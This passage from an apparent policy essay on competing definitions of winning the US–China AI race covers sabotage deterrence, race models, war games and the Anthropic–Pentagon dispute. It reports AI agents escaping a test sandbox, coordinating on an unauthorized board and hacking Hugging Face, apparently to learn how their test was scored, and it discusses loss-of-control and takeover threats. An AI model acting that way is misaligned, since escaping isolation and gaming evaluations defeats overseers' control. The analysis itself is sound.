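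Covert sabotage is attractive partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may never suspect an attack. But sabotage that nobody notices can only delay a project. It can't deter the state from starting another.

The most serious problem is probably knowing when to act. Amodei has already said that AI is speeding up its own development, and a company could move gradually from AI-assisted to fully automated research in the same buildings and with the same chips. Rivals would disagree about when this had happened, and might act too late or attack a harmless project. Inspections would help, although the authors call AI inspectors "speculative but increasingly plausible". Delay matters because, in RAND's account of a decisive economic advantage, the follower can no longer restore the balance after a certain point.

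"Superintelligence Strategy" presents MAIM as the situation that superpowers are already in, regards physical attacks as likely unnecessary, and urges states to clarify the escalation ladder so that none of them escalates by mistake. This only partly answers readers who take the paper as a call to bomb data centers, because it also recommends a policy: governments should expand their means of attacking AI projects through software.

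*Against racing to AGI* doesn't count MAIM as a form of racing because both sides would slow down if it worked as intended. Success would mean that nobody gains a monopoly on superintelligence, and every state that wants to avoid domination would share in that success.

### Kahl's asymmetric bipolarity

Kahl thinks the lead in AI is likely to stay divided between the United States and China, even without sabotage. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, he criticizes the Trump administration for treating the contest as a race with one finish line and one winner. He forecasts an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the two countries are the leading powers but lead in different areas.

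Kahl forecasts a divided outcome. American companies would keep the best models and the most valuable AI services, while Chinese companies would spread slightly less advanced but cheaper AI around the world and gain ground in applying it to machines, factories and infrastructure. The main American advantage is computing power. He says American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's supply and Chinese companies around 10 percent. He thinks the H200 decision made a divided outcome more likely, because it could give Chinese companies enough computing power to compete in the areas where they are already strong.

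Unlike West's account of who is winning now, Kahl's is a prediction that could prove wrong. It depends on his claim that an edge in one area doesn't automatically become an edge in others. If the best models learned to design robots and run factories far better than people can, the country with those models might also take the lead in the areas where Kahl expects China to be ahead. If cheap Chinese AI earned enough money to pay for the best research, China could take the lead in the best models too.

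Bipolarity is also a forecast of how power will be distributed, not a judgment about whether that outcome would be good. Kahl concludes from this forecast that the United States must prepare for a longer competition while working with China on shared risks.

### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government, think policymakers should not rely on any one forecast. They ask three questions. Will AI advance to superintelligence, or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning very good at some tasks, poor at others, and subject to limits? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? And is China racing to build the best models, or mostly planning to imitate them and put them to use? The two possible answers to each question combine to give eight possible worlds.

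| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China racing | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Manage a lead and earn other countries' trust |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Keep racing while strengthening defenses |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Decide how to use a brief lead |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Invest in research for the long term and spread AI early |
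| 6 | No | Hard | No | Consolidate a comfortable lead |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems before Chinese ones |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

The scheme helps explain why people who all want America to win recommend opposite policies. Aschenbrenner's advice suits World 1, where a government might even consider a new Manhattan Project. Secrecy would gain little in World 7, where Sullivan and Feldman suggest it might be better to release safe models openly so that other countries adopt American systems. Washington would make chip controls as strict as it could enforce in World 1, but in World 7 they might in extreme cases do harm.

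Washington should choose the world it thinks most likely, test each policy against it, and then check what the policy would do in the most dangerous worlds. Intelligence agencies would track how fast AI progresses, how quickly others copy that progress, and how Chinese investment changes. A policy that Washington could easily reverse would be safer than one that would be disastrous if it had guessed wrong.

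Sullivan and Feldman define success as using AI to strengthen national security, broadly shared prosperity and democratic values, at home and among allies. This definition applies in all eight worlds and does not require China to lose. But it is very broad, and they don't say how far any of their signals must shift before Washington should change its mind, so an administration attached to a policy could keep believing it was in the world where that policy made sense. The worlds also depend partly on American choices. Sullivan and Feldman recognize that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would probably start racing at once.

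### The case for restraint

In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen set a less demanding standard for winning. They argue that the United States is already secure because of its position and its nuclear weapons, so a gap with a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine that security. The central question is whether a China with powerful AI would threaten the American homeland. They think it would not, but they still want the United States to try to lead in AI.

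On this view, Washington should invest in its own computing power, energy and supply chains, and avoid military commitments that don't make it safer. It should also be wary of using economic coercion, because other countries can retaliate. Lonergan and Jensen report that China controls 98 percent of the world's supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, and processes 90 percent of rare earths. China has already imposed export controls on critical minerals and then withdrawn them during a trade dispute.

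The argument depends heavily on nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI might one day find submarines and mobile missile launchers that are now safely hidden. If it did, a gap in AI could become large enough to matter even to someone who favors restraint. A rival could also threaten the American homeland without a large lead in AI. Kahl told Chivvis that China had already placed malicious software in much of America's critical infrastructure, probably for use in a war. Lonergan and Jensen's test is still useful because it focuses on what a rival could do to the country rather than whose model scores higher.

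### The dispute over end states

Before most American strategists paid much attention to AI, they were already arguing about whether the rivalry with China should have an end. In *Competition Without Catastrophe*, a 2019 Foreign Affairs essay, Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, who both went on to shape Biden's China policy, argued that the earlier policy of engagement had wrongly assumed contact with the West would transform China. They thought it would be a similar mistake to expect competition to make China give in or collapse. They wanted the two countries to coexist, while still competing, on terms favorable to American interests and values in military affairs, economics, politics and global governance.

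Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, former chair of the House committee on competition with China, replied to this view in *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), also in Foreign Affairs. They argued that America must win the competition rather than manage it. In their view, victory would mean that China's communist rulers had given up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and that the Chinese people were looking for ways to govern themselves without repression at home or hostility abroad.

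Pottinger and Gallagher therefore see an end state as a change in the opponent. This is close to Clausewitz's requirement that the enemy give up his intentions, and would be a decisive victory in Gray's sense. Campbell and Sullivan see it as a set of terms that the United States must keep defending, which makes it a strategic advantage. The opponent can stay as it is, and may later try to change the terms.

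Kahl sides with Campbell and Sullivan. He compares Pottinger's end state to that of George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union until it changed or broke up. Kennan's goal is a little stronger than the essay's own definition, since rulers can abandon a contest without losing power. Kahl considers it infeasible and probably reckless to expect competition to destroy China's political system, because the country is large and dynamic, its government is capable, and a policy of maximum pressure might lead to war. He wants the United States to protect its security, prosperity and way of life, and to stay in control of its own future.

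Pottinger and Gallagher's supporters can reply that hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse either. But that example shows how little the criterion helps in judging progress before the contest ends. American officials pursued containment for more than forty years, and for most of that time they could not have told from the state of the Soviet Union whether they were close to winning.

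Some Chinese strategists have expectations that mirror Pottinger's. Zheng Wang writes in Foreign Affairs that they regard America's political divisions as proof that its decline has already begun. He thinks each country can hurt the other but cannot make it strategically irrelevant. If he is right, a government that waits for its rival to fade may wait a very long time, and will have little reason to negotiate terms in the meantime.

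### Success without an end

The obvious objection to an endless competition is that nobody could ever show it had failed, because a government could say every year that it was competing well, whatever happened. Chivvis and Kahl are open to this objection when they agree that competition is more a process than an outcome, since any government that keeps competing fits that description.

A contest with no end can still have a standard for success. A central bank never defeats inflation, but anyone can check each year whether it has met a 2 percent target. A government could do the same in a rivalry over AI by stating its aims in advance, attaching a test to each, and having an independent reviewer report the results every two years. The tests below are illustrative and use the kinds of aims that Kahl, Lonergan and Jensen have in mind.

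| Aim | Sign of failure at a two-year review |
|---|---|
| Security at home | In independent exercises, an AI-assisted attack could cut off a large city's power or water for more than a week |
| Freedom to decide | A rival could withdraw AI services or chips that hospitals or the armed forces need, and replacing them would take more than six months |
| Prosperity | Output per hour has grown more slowly than in comparable economies since the last review |
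| Avoiding war | An AI incident has led either side to attack the other or to put its forces on alert |

By these tests, the United States could have the best models in the world and still be failing because its power grid was defenseless. It could also be doing well while behind in the race for users abroad. The five races that Kahl and Mitre list would be useful as early warnings, since falling behind in one might later threaten an aim, but losing a race would not itself be a failure.

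The government would have to fix the thresholds before it knew the results. Otherwise it could lower the standard until it had won, as Saddam Hussein did. The reviewers should also record how narrowly the country passed each test. If an attack could have cut off a city's water for one day in 2028 and for six days in 2030, the country would have passed both times, but anybody reading the reports could see that it was getting closer to failing.

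Periodic reviews work only if conditions change slowly enough for the reviewers to notice. If one side could go from a small lead to a decisive advantage in a few months, a country might pass every review until the last one and then lose permanently. Anyone who thinks this is likely has good reason to prefer Bostrom's criterion, or to try to make such an advantage impossible, as MAIM is meant to do.

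### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have begun to discuss some of the risks of an endless rivalry. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little more followed until Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Trump and Xi agreed at that meeting to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

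The United States and China formally established their AI dialogue at their September summit in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Each government published its own version of the agreement, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue". The versions are otherwise almost identical. The two sides would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

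A working channel would need much more than this. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each country must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

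On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, but that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later Washington announced the new chip restrictions, and Beijing threatened to retaliate.

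Trump and Xi nevertheless met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. According to the less specific Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese statement on the meeting also promised greater cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own statement.

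As of late November 2026, the two governments have a dialogue, a plan for an incident channel and a broad statement about military decisions. It isn't clear from public accounts whether the dialogue has formally met since September or whether the channel is working. Neither government has publicly defined a "major" military operation or explained how it would check that the other had kept its word. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested after the September summit that its modest results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

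## Winning as keeping AI under human control

Trump and Xi could both endorse human control of AI in military decisions, presumably because neither would gain from a system that nobody controlled. Many writers on AI safety build on this shared interest and treat keeping control as a condition of winning. By this standard, an actor that builds the strongest AI and then loses control of it has not won, however large its lead, and its rivals have probably lost too. In the extreme case, which Bostrom feared, the AI system itself gains a decisive strategic advantage.

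Unlike the other criteria, this one doesn't show whether the United States or China is winning if both keep control of their AI. If either loses control badly enough, it no longer matters which was ahead.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, makes this case against a race between alliances. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) attacks Amodei's plan for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually its opponents would be better off giving up the competition.

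Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He considers the race to build it a suicide race because he thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He expects that if the entente races, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

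His evidence about control mostly concerns the state of research. Companies train language models not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and he considers research on controlling such combinations extremely primitive. He also challenges companies to publish a plan. He argues that a company with a plan would have good reason to share it, because if it lost the race, it would much prefer its competitors to control their AGI. Readers replied with several published sketches of plans, but none included the quantitative guarantees he wants.

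Tegmark would have countries develop only "tool AI", which people can control and use to achieve specific goals. Each government would set safety standards, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and companies could not deploy AGI until they had shown that the risk was low enough. For comparison, he says regulators require a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown to be below one in a million per year. He doesn't think this has to begin with a treaty, because the US government and the Chinese Communist Party each have an interest in stopping their own companies from building something that would remove them from power. Once both had acted, they would have a reason to press other countries to follow.

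One reader asked about arguments that tool AI is no safer than other kinds of AI. Tegmark answered that he had defined tool AI as controllable, and that companies would have to demonstrate control before releasing a system. The reader then complained that "tool AI" was only a new name for safe or controllable AI. Even if the definition is circular, requiring companies to demonstrate control would be a large change in policy.

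### The careful leader

The usual reply is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so a careful developer should build it before a careless one does. Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety that reasons this way and wants its own group to build it first. Amodei's September essay relies on a milder version, in which the leader uses its lead to gain time for safety.

Racing can make sense even for a government that takes the danger seriously. In the discussion under *The Hopium Wars*, a reader pointed out that the choice depends on how likely AGI is to escape control and how likely China is to build it if the United States does not. Suppose the United States would certainly build AGI first if it raced, and would have an even chance of keeping control of it. Suppose also that it regards a Chinese victory as no better than a catastrophe, and a world without AGI as no worse than its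 own safe victory. It should then hold back only if it thinks China is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If it regards a safe Chinese victory as half as good as its own, and China would also have an even chance of keeping control, that threshold falls to 33 percent.

Tegmark thinks China's leaders have reasons of their own to hold back, which would make restraint safer. Some of his readers doubted that either side could rely on this. A government could enforce strict standards on consumer products while secretly pursuing AGI for its armed forces, and a pause in AI would be much harder to verify than one in nuclear weapons. Another reader noted that people who expect to contain AGI in a laboratory may want to build it first so they can study it. Warnings about its dangers might only persuade them to spend more.

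They also disagreed about which outcome to fear. Someone who thinks permanent authoritarian rule is much more likely than loss of control has a stronger reason to race. Tegmark replied that it would still be crazy for such a person to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. This seems right if the alternative is that nobody builds AGI, but the advocates of a careful leader doubt that it is.

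### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level:

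Score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

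Suppose a team can win with an AI that is 60 percent safe, or let a rival win with one that is 90 percent safe. Winning is worth 0.6 to the team, and letting the rival win is worth 0.9 × (1 − e), where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. The team therefore prefers to win only if its enmity is above one third. With an enmity of 0.2, the rival's victory is worth 0.72, so the team should stand aside. With an enmity of 0.5, it is worth only 0.45, so the team prefers to win, even though this raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 40 percent.

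The rival can see this coming. Suppose its capability is 0.3 higher, and both teams know it. The weaker team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below the rival's, which is roughly the choice between 60 and 90 percent. If the weaker team's enmity is above one third, the rival cannot stay at 90 percent without being overtaken. It has to cut its own precautions until the weaker team would rather not compete:

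Leader's safety level = capability gap ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

| Enmity | Leader's safety level with a gap of 0.3 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | 100% | 0% |
| One third | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |

The more capable team wins in every row. Greater enmity doesn't change the winner but makes its victory more dangerous. The formula partly supports both sides of the argument about careful leaders. A leader with a gap of 0.5 could maintain complete safety against a rival with an enmity of 0.5, so a longer lead does help. Making the loser less afraid of losing also helps, and a policy that widened the gap but increased enmity in proportion would gain nothing.

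### What makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They do this for three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. With μ set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
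|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, as does a higher μ, meaning that skill counts for more relative to recklessness. Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when skill matters a good deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

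Surprisingly, the outcome in the model is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners on safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut corners to stay ahead. This result counts against having the two sides watch each other's projects, as mutual assured AI malfunction requires. But the model varies only what teams know about capability. An inspection that showed how safe a rival's project was, but not how advanced it was, might have a different effect.

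The model leaves out a great deal, as its creators acknowledge. Every team has the same enmity towards every other, and the teams go straight to the equilibrium without time to learn or negotiate. No team steals from or sabotages another, and no government regulates them. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, though in practice some make a product more useful. Since nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, the percentages show the direction of each factor's effect but are useless as forecasts.

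The most important omission may be that teams can misjudge their own safety. Suppose a team with no enmity believes its AI would be 95 percent safe, when the true figure is 60 percent. It will try to beat a rival whose AI really is 90 percent safe, thinking that this makes everyone safer. Reducing enmity won't solve this problem, and the argument for a careful leader is especially vulnerable to it, because most contestants probably think they are the careful ones.

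### Playing out the race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes how people acted out an AI race in 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

The game usually has four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions of almost any kind and decides how to divide its AI research. It can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, the facilitator checks whether it is safe, usually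 with a dice roll.

Companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They spent much time telling governments how important safety was, but neglected it until the end or tried to get somebody else to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it. Some players agreed to pause before anyone had reached AGI, and their games often ended better.

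In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In a few games, the parties agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but when the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, at least one usually defected. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events.

Several teams often finished on the same turn, and the story ended badly if any one of their systems was unsafe. This is harsher than the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where only the winner's precautions count. If three teams each deploy a system with an independent 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is about 51 percent.

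The facilitators live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, but they also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They had seen too many losing sides start a war because they feared for their survival. In the model's terms, such an agreement would lower enmity. But the winner would have to keep its promise once nobody could force it to, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this would take an unprecedented degree of cooperation on technology that states consider highly secret.

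The games are weak evidence about the real world. The three facilitators designed the game, judged the moves and co-wrote the paper. They deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, and designed the game so that companies would outpace any government that did not act early, so it was to be expected that governments reacted too slowly. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most sessions took place in Britain or the United States, or online, and players acting as the Chinese government were generally responsible about safety, which may reflect who the players were more than how Beijing would behave.

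The refusal to delay deployment is more telling, because many of these players worked in AI governance or were training to, and presumably knew the risks. But nobody dies from a bad dice roll in a game, and a player who waits may miss the end of it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its own AI agents. An unreleased model reportedly escaped its testing environment, gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July.

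METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from each other. But they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

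This was far from a takeover. The agents seem to have been seeking information about a test, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew they were responsible. The episode shows that a leading developer can be wrong about its own precautions and take a week to find out. It doesn't show that more capable systems will be uncontrollable, because a better-designed test might have prevented it. In the model, a team knows what safety level it has chosen, whereas OpenAI wrongly believed it had isolated its agents.

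The attack is also relevant to Grace's argument that many copies of an AI might fail to act as a unit because they would work for different owners. These agents had the same owner, and hundreds of them cooperated even though their owner had tried to keep them apart.

### The employees' letter

Days after the incident became public, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The first 1,134 signatories, among them chief executives and chief scientists, came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives a later total of 1,224 and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

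The letter's signatories write that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They think society may need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. As Fortune (2026) reports, they say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

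The letter treats loss of control as a danger that competitors share, and no signatory claims that a victory for their own employer would remove it. Tegmark thinks that each government, once it understood the danger, would stop its own companies out of self-interest, whereas the signatories think that each side needs to know the others will slow down too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is even more pessimistic, at least in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if everyone stopped. If the signatories are right, ways of checking that others have slowed down would be enough, but in a true prisoner's dilemma an agreement would also need penalties for breaking it.

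Signatories gave up little by signing the letter, since it committed nobody to slow down. It doesn't specify what would justify slowing down or who would decide. Mowshowitz reasonably treats the letter as evidence of what people inside the companies expect, and concludes that many of them think automated research will speed up soon and are terrified of what might follow.

### Existential security

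A slowdown would give people more time, but it would not by itself ensure that humans stay in control. In *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, Convergence Analysis argues that the aim should be "existential security", a state in which the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that people can plan their future carefully.

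The risk has to be negligible because even a small one adds up. With a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of getting through a century. Convergence Analysis wants the expected time to failure to be at least several hundred years, and perhaps thousands. At one failure in a thousand years, the chance of getting through a century is about 90 percent. The group thinks mutual assured destruction does not meet this standard because it depends on leaders acting rationally. Mutual assured AI malfunction would presumably fail for the same reason, although its proposers don't intend it to last for decades.

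Convergence Analysis adds that a secure world should keep its options open. A dictatorship that could never fall might be free of existential risk from AI, but it would leave people unable to correct their mistakes. The group also wants a plausible strategy for reaching the goal, one that people can act on and that works under many assumptions about AI. It considers three routes without choosing between them.

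One way to keep AI under human control is a moratorium, an international agreement to stop AI development beyond some threshold. Humanity could lift the ban later if it learns how to build more capable systems safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has described a strict version that would shut down all large computing clusters, track every AI chip, allow no exceptions for armed forces, and destroy illegal data centers by airstrike if necessary. Convergence Analysis thinks a moratorium would need unprecedented coordination, because AI promises both military advantage and enormous peacetime benefits. Countries have largely stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, which have few peacetime uses, but have done much worse at limiting fossil fuels, which everybody wants. Enforcement would also become harder over time. One of Tegmark's readers expects that better algorithms could make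 dangerous AI possible on home computers in about ten years, and that governments would then have to control home computers too.

Another route is an "AI leviathan", a well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. Several countries might create it together, or the first to develop such a system might impose it on the rest and so also win by Bostrom's criterion. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested something similar in 1945, when he wrote that the United States could use its temporary monopoly on the atomic bomb to force other countries to disarm. An AI leviathan would solve the problem of enforcement, but only if its builders already knew how to control such a system. A mistake in its design might be permanent, but if humans kept the power to correct it, malicious or foolish people might misuse that power.

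Convergence Analysis says a leviathan isn't worth building if it is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed. It would make more sense to compare the chance of bad goals with the chance that the moratorium fails. If a leviathan had a 40 percent chance of bad goals and a moratorium had a 30 percent chance of success, the leviathan would not be worth building under the group's rule. But the moratorium would fail 70 percent of the time, so the leviathan would be safer if either failure meant catastrophe.

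The remaining route is defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Governments and companies would develop protective technologies, such as better cybersecurity and defenses against engineered diseases, faster than the weapons they protect against. Countries could go on competing, and no technology would be off limits forever. But private companies have no particular reason to put defense first, so governments would have to pay them to do it or ban the most dangerous work. A ban that needed international agreement would face the same problems as a moratorium. It can also be hard to tell in advance whether a technology will mostly help attackers or defenders. An AI system that finds flaws in software, for example, helps whichever side uses it first. Convergence Analysis suspects that defensive acceleration would work better alongside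 a moratorium than in place of one.

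## Winning as the final say over how AI is used

If people keep control of AI, they still have to settle which of them decides what it does. Governments, AI developers, courts and the public all claim a share of that decision. None of them expects to destroy the others, since governments need suppliers, and suppliers need customers and a legal system. The winner has authority over how AI is used, meaning that its decision stands when others object. Europe's lead in regulation, which West counts as winning a race, is authority of this kind.

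### Three tests of power

Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about how to tell who has power. Robert Dahl, an American scholar of democracy, wrote in "The Concept of Power" (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he studied disputed decisions on redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and recorded whose proposals succeeded and whose failed. Under this test, an actor wins by getting its way in an open decision.

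Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that Dahl's method misses disputes that never reach a decision. A company that dominates a town may never have to fight a pollution rule, because no councillor thinks it worth proposing one. An actor wins by this second test if it keeps a matter off the agenda.

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes added that the most effective power may be the power to shape what other people want, so that they have no grievance to raise. By this test, an actor wins when others come to share its preferences. This test is the hardest to apply because people who agree with their government may simply find its arguments good, and anyone who claims the government manipulated these people must show what they would otherwise have wanted.

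Suppose a government wants AI to listen to every phone call in the country. It wins by Dahl's test if it passes a law allowing this over its opponents' votes. It wins by Bachrach and Baratz's test if it buys the system as routine equipment and the legislature never debates it. It wins by Lukes's test if, after some years, most citizens would feel unsafe without the system.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

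The best-documented contest over who has the final say on how AI is used began with two sentences in a contract. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence, among other things, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

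In the fall of 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. It also said that dropping these limits would betray the company's founding purpose. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes his statement that the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

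The Department did not want any supplier to be able to overrule it. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that his other suppliers "would never hold any veto power". He seems to have cared more about this than about the two uses in dispute. The radio station WFMD reports that a Pentagon spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If the spokesman was right, the two sides were fighting over who could forbid uses that neither of them planned.

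The final say is still worth fighting over. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, Thayer (2026) argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic answered that the Department could buy from someone else, and offered to help it switch.

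Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would either label it a risk to the military's supply chain or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve. Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Around the same time, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

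### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and on 9 March Anthropic filed one lawsuit in California and another in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth bar Anthropic from federal work and from business with military contractors | Department |
| 26 March | The California court suspends those measures and one designation | Anthropic |
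| 8 April | The Washington court refuses to suspend the other designation | Department |
| 27 August | The California court rules the measures before it unlawful | Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the other designation by two votes to one | Department |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found no evidence of the risk that the statute covers, which is that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what anyone asks it. Her final order permanently blocks the measures against Anthropic but leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

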